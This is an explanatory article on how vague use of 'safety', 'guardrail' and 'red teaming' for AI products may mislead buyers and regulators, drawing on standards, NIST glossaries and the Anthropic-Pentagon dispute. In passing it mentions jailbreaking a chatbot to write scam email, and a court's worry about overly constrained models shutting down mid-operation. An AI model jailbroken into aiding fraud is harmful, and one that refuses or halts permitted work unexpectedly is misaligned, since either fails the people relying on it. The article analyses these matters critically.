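# How Loose Use of "Safety", "Guardrail" and "Red Teaming" Affects Trust in AI Products

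## What the words are said to do to buyers and regulators

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products describe the products' protections with a few words, chiefly "safety", "guardrail" and "red teaming". Typical sales copy reads "red-teamed, with built-in guardrails for safe use". Engineers, lawyers, standards bodies and marketing departments use these words to mean different things. Since at least 2023, critics have argued that these differences do harm because buyers and regulators assume the strongest meaning when the product meets only a weaker one, and so believe it protects them better than anyone has shown.

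Most of these products run on a large language model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as writing or summarising. A filter is a separate check that blocks or flags user input or model output that looks harmful. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, adds its own filters to the safeguards that come with each model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past such protections. A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and scoring that lets people compare systems. It covers only what its designers put into it. For example, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), two systems with similar safety scores on ordinary prompts can differ substantially in how easily an attacker bypasses their safeguards.

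### One sentence, several possible products

The sales line above is a composite, but it resembles real ones. In training material for its Agentforce product, Salesforce cites guardrails, "ethical red-teaming" and a use policy as the means of keeping AI within "safe and ethical parameters". Someone new to the field could read a lot into these words.

| Words | What a stranger could take them to mean | What they may refer to |
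|---|---|---|
| "red-teamed" | Independent experts attacked the product as a real adversary would, and the maker fixed what they found | Staff tried difficult prompts, perhaps on an earlier version, and reworded some instructions |
| "built-in" | The protection comes with the product and works without further effort | Safeguards in another company's model, or settings that the customer has to configure |
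| "guardrails" | Something stops harmful output | A filter, a written instruction to the model, a log entry, or a policy that customers accept |
| "safe use" | Nobody will come to harm | Fewer offensive replies on some test, or use that complies with the seller's terms |

Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* shows the spread in the "guardrails" row on a single page. It uses the word for a policy that forbids customers to send spam, instructions to the software that typically begin "Always" or "Never", and security controls against malicious prompts. A contract term, a request to a model and a technical control fail in quite different ways. The page also lists "toxicity detection", which flags potentially harmful replies. Flagging a reply lets the customer respond to it but does not necessarily stop it from reaching anyone.

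SchoolAI's *Transparent, teacher-controlled AI* has a heading about rigorous safety testing through red-teaming. Under it, the company says it runs adversarial tests and updates its prompts when it finds a problem. In the next paragraph, it says it is still hiring a dedicated red team to do comprehensive testing and plans to publish the findings. None of this is false, and the second paragraph is more candid than most sales copy, but a reader who stops at the heading will think the testing is further along than it is. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* uses "red-teaming" for manual and semi-automated testing for weaknesses that include plain inaccuracy, which can occur without an adversary.

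The term "built-in" doesn't specify whether the model or the product has the protection. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) says public debate often confuses the safety of underlying models with the safety of the products people use every day. Standards writers warn against using "safe" as an unqualified adjective.

### The claim as three links

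Khlaaf (2023) made an early and careful version of the criticism in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits. Some terms imply that a system meets established safety and security requirements. Khlaaf argued that using them without the rigour they imply can mislead people about which requirements the system meets, and may give "a false sense of assurance and safety". (Assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check.) Khlaaf described these as possible effects, reasoning from how engineers use the terms, and did not measure anyone's beliefs.

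Later writers extended the concern about false reassurance to governments. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes red-teaming as a way to reassure the public, governments and investors, and reports the worry that it amounts to "security theater", or protection for show. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) interprets red-teaming partly as a signal to policymakers that companies already have the problem under control. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the revised vocabulary also does practical damage, because it helps broad tests of a model's capabilities displace traditional safety assessment, including in defence. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns companies that guardrails alone create "a false sense of security". The warning may be right, but Palo Alto Networks sells security products, which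 is a reason to ask for evidence.

The claim contains three statements, and any of them can hold while the next one fails:

- Variation: one word covers practices of different strength.
- Belief: the reader assumes the strong sense.
- Action: the reader acts on that assumption by buying, deploying, or checking less.

Variation is the easiest to establish. Someone has to collect uses of a word and compare the practices behind them. It would fail if those practices turned out to be about equally strong, or if sellers routinely stated which one they meant. The pages from Salesforce and SchoolAI already count in its favour, and so does expert opinion. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) finds people in technical and policy circles using those two terms interchangeably or inconsistently. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that draws on interviews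 and an expert workshop, give "AI security" as an example: it may refer to protecting AI systems from cyberattack or to what advanced AI means for national security. (Four of the group work for firms that sell red-teaming or monitoring, an interest they disclose.)

Document analysis cannot show what readers believe. The cleanest experiment would randomly assign people to read a product description with or without the word "red-teamed", ask how many of 100 harmful requests they expect the product to stop, and compare their answers with a test result. If the word did not change the estimates, or if readers already assumed its weak sense, the argument that loose wording inflates trust would fail. Gekker and colleagues propose that the field test whether definitions improve comprehension and run large surveys of how different professions use the terms. Regulators are harder to study this way,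 so the evidence about them lies mostly in the rules they write and how they enforce them.

Testing whether inflated beliefs change what people do requires records of behaviour, such as contracts signed, systems deployed and hours spent checking. In *AI Vendor Race*, written for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) advises technology chief executives to build AI guardrails in order to shorten sales cycles "by removing friction for buyers". This is a prediction about buyers, which Lee does not test. Even if guardrails did shorten sales cycles, that would not show that buyers had been misled, since a buyer who signs sooner because of a protection that works has made no mistake. Inflated beliefs make no difference to behaviour if people who hold them buy and check just as other people do.

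Two studies, which tested warnings rather than reassuring words, suggest that it is unsafe to infer people's behaviour from their stated trust in AI, or their trust from their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them, and some saw a label disclosing the flattery. The label slightly lowered their moral trust in the system (by 0.18 standard deviations) and their trust in its performance (by 0.11), but had limited effect on how far they went along with the advice. *Safety Nudges* (2026) found that after a period with on-screen risk reminders, users scrutinised individual answers more and thought the chatbot less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots showed no corresponding change. This study compared users before and after, so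 the reminders may not account for all of the difference.

Wording can shift policy preferences at least a little. *AI is Like…*, LawAI's literature review of metaphors, describes a 2011 study in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "virus" readers leaned more towards public-health measures, but most of them still chose law and order. If "guardrail" affects lawmakers in a similar way, it would probably shift their preferences only partially.

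### Perceived and demonstrated protection

Perceived protection is how much protection a buyer, user or regulator believes a product gives. Demonstrated protection is how much protection published tests or other evidence show it gives under stated conditions. The critics' claim is about the gap between the two.

The distinction is older than current AI products. Schneier (2008), in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, observed that English uses one word for both feeling secure and being secure, and that people make most of their trade-offs based on the feeling. According to Schneier, the two usually match, but they differ when people cannot notice the difference, either because they have too few good and bad examples to draw a conclusion from or because emotion gets in the way. People can soon tell from crime figures that a burglar alarm is useless, but they may never learn this about a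 defence against a rare attack.

Suppose a buyer believes that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and a test on similar traffic shows that it stops 85%. The buyer expects 1% of harmful requests to get through, but 15% do, so a gap of 14 percentage points means 15 times as many failures as expected. A school that sees 200 harmful requests a year would plan for two failures and get thirty. In general, if *p* is the share the buyer believes the filter stops and *d* is the share the test shows, failures run at (1 − *d*)/(1 − *p*) times the expected rate. The same 14-point gap has a much smaller proportional effect when the buyer expects less of the filter. If the buyer believes it stops 64% and the test shows 50%, there are about 1.4 times as many failures as expected.

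The school might not notice the failure from the filter's own records, since a filter that doesn't recognise a message as harmful wouldn't log it as harmful. This is Schneier's condition for the feeling of security to differ from the reality.

The figure of 85 also has limits. If the testers used only 100 requests, sampling error puts the true figure anywhere from about 77 to 91, which means 9 to 23 times as many failures as the buyer expects. The figure holds for traffic like that in the test, and determined attackers may get through far more often. It also leaves out false positives, the harmless requests that the filter blocks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100 out of 100.

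The terms "perceived protection" and "demonstrated protection" have two more limits. Few buyers have a number like 99 in mind, so researchers have to elicit perceived protection, and the way they ask will affect the answer. Demonstrated protection is missing when nobody has published a test, but that reflects a lack of evidence, and the product may still be good.

### Drift, ambiguity, lies and wrong numbers

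Term drift occurs when people start applying a word to different or more things, while the expectations attached to its older meaning remain. Khlaaf's example is red teaming, which in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers came to use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it. If a bank's security officer reads "red-teamed" and pictures a staged attack, the officer misunderstands what was tested, even though nobody has said anything untrue.

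A seller who prints "red-teamed" without having run any adversarial test is lying, and the lie is enough to explain the buyer's mistake. A seller who prints 99 when the test showed 85 is exaggerating. Everyone agrees on what 99 means, so repeating the test would expose the false figure. Honest ambiguity occurs when two professions each have a settled meaning for a term, as with the two senses of "AI security", and neither thinks of the other's. Asking which meaning is intended usually clears up the confusion.

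These distinctions are hard to draw in practice. A seller may choose a word whose meaning has drifted because readers will overestimate what it means, and outsiders can seldom know the motive. Drift also doesn't always mislead people. Khan Academy, which offers an AI tutor, uses "red teaming" loosely in its list of precautions, but it corrects the impression on the same page by telling users that the AI may make errors and that inappropriate content is possible.

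### Other explanations

Buyers may discount what sellers tell them. Munshaw's *The cybersecurity trust reality in 2026* reports a survey of 5,000 IT and security decision-makers in 17 countries, in which only 5% said that they and their organisation fully trust their cybersecurity vendors. Sophos' *Only 5% of organizations have full trust in their cybersecurity vendors* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, the strongest driver of trust was evidence buyers can verify, such as independent assessments and certifications. Sophos, itself a vendor, commissioned the survey. "Full trust" is also a very high bar, and buyers without it can still misread "guardrail". People can also keep using a source they distrust. In the Ponemon Institute's *The State of Cybersecurity Marketing Influence 2026*, a study of 320 enterprise decision-makers made with a marketing firm, a majority agreed that marketers'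 information informs their purchases.

Some buyers may deploy AI products without believing the claims of protection. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* covers a survey by the training company SANS Institute. In one year, the share of professionals actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78%, while the share reporting significant AI shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats rose from 45% to 63%. Competitive pressure or orders from management could produce that pattern. A rise in deployment alone is therefore poor evidence that protective words have misled buyers.

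Another defence of loose words is that they are useful. LawAI points out that a broad term such as "ethical AI" can let people who disagree about the details support the same policy. Gekker and colleagues, who want clearer terms, also warn that standardising too early can suppress legitimate debate. The British digital agency dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* records a staff argument over whether the metaphor misleads clients. One side said it creates an illusion of safety. The other replied that the word is already in common use and that campaigning against it might waste effort. Both agreed on being open about the risks, whatever the word. This defence is strongest for a policy coalition or an engineering team, whose members can ask each other what they mean, and much weaker for someone reading a product page.

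The most difficult alternative explanation for the critics is that people may overrate the protection in AI products because they overrate AI in general. Bengio and colleagues use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and Salesforce lists it among the risks of the kind of product it sells. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that AI-written summaries were more persuasive for participants who already had more trust in AI, whether the summaries stressed benefits or harms. If general trust in AI is the main cause, removing "guardrails" from a product page could leave buyers just as overconfident. An experiment that varied the word and recorded each reader's prior trust in AI could separate the effect of the wording from that of general trust, and could well find that both contribute.

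Seven kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Definitions in standards and glossaries, everyday usage, and reviews of what testers have done show how the terms vary in meaning. Vendors' disclosures and product tests show what has been demonstrated about the products, which can be compared with what people believe about them. Experiments and surveys measure those beliefs, and some also record behaviour. Legal records show what lawmakers and enforcers took the words to mean. Cybersecurity offers a longer history of similar terms, in a market where buyers also found it hard to judge quality.

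## How standards and glossaries define safety and red teaming

Standards bodies agreed on a meaning for "safety", and began warning people about the word, decades before AI tutors went on sale. The main text is Guide 51, written for people who draft standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both worldwide federations of national standards bodies, publish it jointly. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

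This definition depends on what risk, harm and tolerable risk mean. Risk combines the probability of a harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. So if engineers call a product safe in this sense, someone should have worked out who will use it and how they will misuse it, listed the hazards, estimated the risk from each, and reduced every risk above the tolerable level, though some risk always remains. Nobody can check a claim that a product is safe without knowing the context and the tolerable level of risk.

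ISO/IEC require drafters to consider misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", which would surely include pupils trying to trick a school chatbot. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an insulting or biased reply counts as harm only if it damages someone's health or property, whereas AI companies often treat such replies as a safety matter in themselves. To reduce risk, ISO/IEC put design that removes the hazard first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. By analogy, a chatbot's filter would be a guard and its use policy would be information.

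### "Protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet"

Since its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the Guide has also advised drafters not to put "safety" before a product's name. The second edition, *Safety aspects* (1999), made the advice stricter.

| | 1990 | 1999 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" |
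| Where the advice stands | In a note under the definition | In a clause of its own | In a clause of its own, with a paragraph on how the public misunderstands "safe" |
| "Safety" as an adjective | "Although not incorrect", drafters need not use it | Drafters should avoid it | Drafters should avoid it when it adds no useful information |
| What readers are likely to hear | A guarantee of freedom from risks of harm | A guarantee of freedom from risk | An assurance of freedom from risk |
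| Example of a better name | "Protective helmet" | Adds "non-slip floor-covering" | Changes this to "slip resistant floor-covering" |

The definition has hardly changed. The drafters treated "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms in 2014, so the latest change of wording did not alter the meaning. (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* attributes the 2014 wording to the 1999 edition, but the error has no consequences.) The advice changed more: it became stricter in 1999, and in 2014 it gained a condition that allows useful compounds such as "safety standard", which the drafters themselves use throughout.

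I like the change from "non-slip" to "slip resistant" most, because no floor can prevent every slip.

The drafters do not explain the change, but it follows their own rule of replacing "safe" with the product's objective. Under that rule, a "safe AI tutor" might become an "AI tutor with a filter for sexual content". A school could then see what the maker was trying to do, though not how well the filter works.

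The 2014 paragraph on public misunderstanding bears directly on the critics' claim about belief. According to ISO/IEC, the general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it really means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. A joint group of consumer-policy and safety specialists prepared the text, and at least 75% of the national bodies that voted had to approve it before publication. It is the considered judgement of experienced people, who have given much the same warning since 1990, but they were thinking of products such as helmets and floors, and the clause cites no survey or experiment measuring what people believe. The advice is also meant for people who write standards, so a marketing department that prints "safe AI" does not violate it.

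### Two glossary entries for red teaming

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps an online glossary of security terms with separate entries for the older and newer senses of red teaming. The *red team* entry comes from a 2022 glossary for national security systems, and the *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry comes from NIST's own guidance on software development.

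| | "Red team" | "Artificial intelligence red-teaming" |
|---|---|---|
| What the term names | An authorised group of people | A structured testing effort |
| Target | An enterprise's security posture | An AI system |
| Independence | Separate from the defenders, the "Blue Team" | Often in collaboration with AI developers |
| Realism | Imitates a potential adversary, in an operational environment | Often in a controlled environment, with no mention of an adversary |
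| Purpose | To improve cybersecurity by showing what successful attacks do and what works for defenders | To find flaws and vulnerabilities |

To test whether a bank's defenders notice an attack, a red team in the older sense might send staff fake invoices, log in with a stolen password and try to move money, with the bank's AI assistant as one of several ways in. AI red-teaming might take place on a test copy of the assistant, where testers and developers try prompts until it gives discriminatory advice about loans. That exercise would not be expected to set off alarms, so it would not test the bank's defenders. Either exercise could miss problems that the other finds.

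The two entries differ less on independence than a buyer might expect. The older one separates attackers from defenders, but a company's own employees could still form the red team. Neither entry requires anyone to fix the flaws that testers find. A buyer who assumes that outside experts attack the product and that its maker then fixes every flaw is assuming more than even the cybersecurity definition requires. Working with developers is not in itself a weakness, since they can give testers access that an outsider would struggle to get.

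Because the AI entry says "often", it also covers outsiders who mount a realistic attack on a live AI product, provided their testing has some structure. The entry includes both strong and weak practice, so a seller can use the term correctly and still tell the buyer very little. Khlaaf suggests calling much of this work boundary testing or stress testing, names that don't imply a staged attack. In such testing, engineers try unusual inputs to discover unknown ways a system can fail.

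The AI entry repeats, word for word, the first sentence of a definition in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The entry leaves out the second sentence (Federal Register, 2023), so it doesn't mention that dedicated "red teams" using adversarial methods most often do the work. That sentence also gives examples of what they look for: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, commenting on the Order, observed that even the full definition is not limited to security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks.

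In March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published a third definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report on attacks against AI systems. They define AI red teaming as structured testing that often adopts adversarial methods. They leave out the controlled environment and the developers, and their examples no longer include discriminatory outputs. The US government published these three different definitions in less than two years, and none sets a minimum for how long, how hard or how realistically anyone must test.

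The Order told the Secretary of Energy to develop "model guardrails" against nuclear, biological and other threats, but its 33 definitions, which include "testbed" and "watermarking", do not cover "guardrail" or "safety". The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for either word, although it describes one type of attack as removing a model's "safety interventions". They did not intend the glossary to be exhaustive, so the omission is not a fault, but a buyer who wants to hold a seller to the word "guardrail" cannot find a definition in either text.

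### Doing what its makers intended

In AI research, "safety" often means alignment, the aim of making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that this confuses system requirements with safety, which engineers keep separate. In this argument, human values are requirements, since they describe what people want the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do to others, including when it works exactly as its makers intended.

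Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and cause a crash by doing so.

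Khlaaf argues that developers need a risk assessment however good their intentions are, because well-intended specifications still produce harms that nobody foresaw, especially in systems this complex. This is a reply to the obvious objection that a fully aligned system would also be safe, since human values include not hurting people. Khlaaf's reply seems right for a buyer, because "aligned with human values" describes an aim and gives no information about the remaining risk.

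*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, extends the argument to defence and calls the problem "safety revisionism". One of its examples is the safety case, traditionally an engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The safety threshold is set first, based on an analysis of what risk society will accept, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this by using a safety case to set the threshold. They also object that AI companies make claims without numbers or clear definitions, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe".

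In traditional safety engineering, Safety Integrity Levels rate a protective function by how often it may fail when needed, from between 1% and 10% of the time at the lowest level to between 0.001% and 0.01% at the highest. A filter that let through 15 of every 100 harmful requests would not meet even the lowest level. The comparison is rough because attackers can choose requests to get past the filter, whereas machine faults are not deliberate. Khlaaf concedes that nobody can yet quantify the failures of AI models as engineers do for control systems. AI developers may therefore be unable to supply the figures that the strict vocabulary requires. Khlaaf and West would answer that developers should then stop using terms that signal compliance with military standards.

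Like Khlaaf's earlier warning about false assurance, their fear that officials will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety" is based on how the terms differ. They also say that loose use of "safety" has damaged the reputation of the word's older, stricter sense, a harm that critics of sales copy seldom mention. When US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants instead, he was treating safety as an obstacle to reliability, although safety engineering in the older sense is part of what makes power plants reliable.

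### The case for a wider sense, and the line between safety and security

The wider sense of "safety" comes from the AI safety field. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Lin, Sun and Shroff, that field took shape from the mid-2000s around the question of whether people could control hypothetical systems far more capable than any that existed. Its researchers were naming a different problem rather than misusing an engineering term. As AI products spread, some of them extended the word to further harms. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

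One practical argument for including deliberate harm in "safety" is that someone who loses money to an AI-written scam is no better off than someone who loses it by accident. A government that wants to reduce both kinds of harm also needs a word that covers them. Guide 51 gives the wider sense some support too, since it requires drafters to plan for foreseeable misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff accept that a broad meaning can be useful in public debate and high-level policy, but they object that it hides which protection a system needs.

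They propose dividing the field by intent, so that safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation when the message arrives. If noise on the line has altered the text, the numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new number to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which requires a secret key. Similarly, a product can pass every test for accidental failure and still have no defence against attack.

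Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means keeping the system from harming its surroundings, and security means keeping hostile surroundings from harming the system. The two approaches often agree, but they can classify even an ordinary case differently, such as a user jailbreaking a chatbot to write a scam email. This is a security problem if judged by intent, but if judged by direction, the attack on the chatbot is a security matter and the harm to the victim is a safety matter. Under the broad definition in the 2025 report, preventing the scam is part of AI safety. A vendor that advertises "safety testing" may or may not have tested for this, and could defend either choice with a published definition.

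Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), explains that computer scientists usually translate both "safety" and "security" into Chinese as *anquan*. The research area "security-informed safety" can therefore become roughly "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from diplomatic and public protection, for security. Laws and existing standards would keep their official names.

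Zhao gives a hypothetical example of how the single word might lead reviewers to overlook attacks. The makers of a self-driving car argue that they have a safeguard for every hazard they identified. An attacker could invalidate that argument by bypassing the check on software updates and changing how the car perceives the road. If the review documents describe everything as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never request evidence about attackers. Zhao says Chinese researchers know that safety and security differ, but they have to infer the distinction from context each time. If the shared word does cause oversights, Chinese-language reviews should miss attacks more often than comparable English ones, and researchers could test this.

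### When the name changes and the work does not

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The British government had announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Zhao notes that the renaming announcement placed national security and criminal misuse at the centre of the institute's work. For a few months, only the American institute still had "safety" in its name, and the title page of the March 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues lists one contributor from the "U.S. AI Safety Institute" and another from the "U.K. AI Security Institute".

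On 3 June, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan that would have kept "safety" in the name, along with a draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. FedScoop also judged that the new center's main role, evaluating the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI systems, appeared "more or less the same". Carvao (2025) saw a deeper change, from reducing long-term risk and being accountable to the public towards innovation and speed. Both accounts could be right, since an organisation can keep its tasks but change which it puts first. But someone who knew only the names might conclude that the government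 had stopped testing AI for danger.

The American body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the same acronym. The new name reflects President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which arguably includes spam filters. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually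 means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

The wording has changed a great deal and the legal definitions have not, but comparing either one would not show whether readers of a federal web page now think the software is more capable than they did in August. Comparing definitions of "safety" and "red-teamed" has the same limit. The definitions differ, sometimes within one glossary, but a buyer may never have had any of them in mind.

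## What "guardrail" means in law, contracts, sales and engineering

*Fall protection systems and falling object protection*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a guardrail at the edge of a factory platform to have a top rail 42 inches (107 cm) above the floor, give or take 3 inches. The top rail must withstand a downward or outward force of at least 200 pounds (890 newtons) at any point along its length, and it may not sag below 39 inches under a downward load of that size. The midrail must withstand 150 pounds.

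The same rule uses a separate term, "warning line", for a rope, wire, tape or chain that marks off a work area. The line must be clearly visible from 25 feet away and, on a roof, at least 6 or 15 feet from the edge, depending on the work. The employer must also make sure workers stay inside the area. A warning line shows people where to stop but, unlike a guardrail, doesn't physically stop them. AI companies use "guardrail" for both kinds of protection.

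Road barriers have to pass crash tests. The Federal Highway Administration's *Longitudinal Barriers* lists six test levels. For the lowest three, testers drive an 1,100 kg car and a 2,270 kg pickup truck into the barrier at an angle of 25 degrees, at 50 km/h for the first level, 70 km/h for the second and 100 km/h for the third. The fourth level adds a delivery-type truck at 15 degrees and 90 km/h. This truck weighs 22,000 pounds (about 10 tonnes), according to the Texas transportation department's *Roadside Safety Hardware Crash Criteria*. The top two levels replace it with 36-tonne articulated lorries. The current tests use a larger and taller pickup than the earlier ones because the vehicles on the road had changed.

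The test speed of 100 km/h and angle of 25 degrees come from real accidents. According to the Iowa Department of Transportation, each is roughly the 85th percentile for crashes on fast roads, so most vehicles that leave the road hit a barrier more slowly or at a shallower angle. Testers aim for the spot where the barrier is most likely to fail. The department still warns that roadside devices "aren't designed to handle all possible conditions". A physical guardrail therefore has limits that a highway engineer can look up.

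### A law that never arrived

In September 2024 the Australian government published a proposal for ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. They were duties for companies that develop or deploy AI, and according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute they centred on testing, transparency and accountability. A legal guardrail of this kind restrains the company and affects the product only through what the company does.

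The government dropped the idea fifteen months later. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported on 2 December that the country would rely on existing laws to manage emerging risks. The new National AI Plan, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the existing legal frameworks as "robust". Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025).

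Australians lost no existing protection, because the ten guardrails had never been binding and the general law still applied. But for more than a year the "mandatory guardrails" were only a proposal, and someone who had seen only the phrase could easily have thought they were in force.

### Limits in a contract

*Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (Bloomberg Law, 17 February 2026) reported a disagreement between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The "guardrails" Anthropic wanted were limits on what the customer could do with the product. They were meant to stop the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything legal.

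Anthropic's chief executive used the word differently. Amodei (2026) called the two contract limits "safeguards" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He used "guardrails" for what the military would need before it could responsibly deploy fully autonomous weapons, and wrote that these "don't exist today". Someone who followed both the news and the statement could have concluded that the guardrails Anthropic was refusing to remove did not exist.

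Two days later, OpenAI, which had just signed its own deal with the Pentagon, used the word even more broadly. It said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it thought its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". It listed contract terms, software it runs to check how the military uses the models, a restriction to cloud computing, and OpenAI staff with security clearances. But in the same announcement it criticised other AI companies for removing "safety guardrails" and relying mainly on usage policies, which implies that a usage policy is not a guardrail.

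These protections give a buyer or citizen different assurances. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it, but only after the breach. A software check might block the forbidden use as it happened. The contract's clause on autonomous weapons is also narrower than OpenAI's announced principle, which rules out any use of its technology to direct such weapons. As first published, the clause rules this out only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the device itself, which a cloud-only deal does not permit. If that is right, the restriction to the cloud protects against uses that the clause would allow.

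Anthropic's dispute ended up in court. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the government said it distrusted the company and feared "undisclosed guardrails" built into its products. The dispute had started over what a customer had agreed to, but it was now at least partly about what might be hidden in the software.

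On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A built-in restriction might shut a model down mid-operation, but a contract term cannot. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on both Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

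None of this shows that the word "guardrail" caused the government's fear. Claude does have built-in restrictions, and the government gave distrust of the company as a separate reason. In August another federal judge, Rita Lin, had struck down a parallel designation, finding no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". ABC News reported that her ruling was still in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to one.

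In the dispute, the Pentagon worried that Claude's guardrails might be stronger than Anthropic had disclosed, and it trusted the product less. That makes the dispute an awkward example for critics of loose wording, who expect buyers to trust a product too much when they overestimate its guardrails.

### The sales meaning

In the marketing of business software, "guardrail" can cover almost anything that keeps AI under control. *What Are AI Guardrails?*, a Salesforce page by De Leon, who works in product marketing, defines guardrails as layers and mechanisms that "ensure autonomous systems operate safely, ethically, and within defined business boundaries". The word "ensure" implies a guaranteed result, but De Leon later says that no single guardrail catches every risk.

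In *What are AI guardrails?*, IBM's Krantz and Jonker (2025) count cleaned training data, encryption, access controls and activity logs as guardrails, and call a company's overall AI governance a "zeroth" guardrail. By this definition, a company that encrypted its servers but never checked what its chatbot told customers would still have AI guardrails. Krantz and Jonker compare guardrails to highway barriers, which "don't slow the car down", but later warn that real-time filtering can slow AI systems down. The comparison therefore misleads readers about speed as well as protection.

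The consulting firm McKinsey uses the highway comparison more carefully in an undated explainer that draws on articles from 2024. It points out that highway barriers do not eliminate deaths and injuries, and that AI guardrails do not guarantee complete safety either. But it also describes "hallucination guardrails", which "ensure" that AI-generated content contains nothing factually wrong or misleading. That claim is false despite the general caveat, because no existing filter can do this for every subject.

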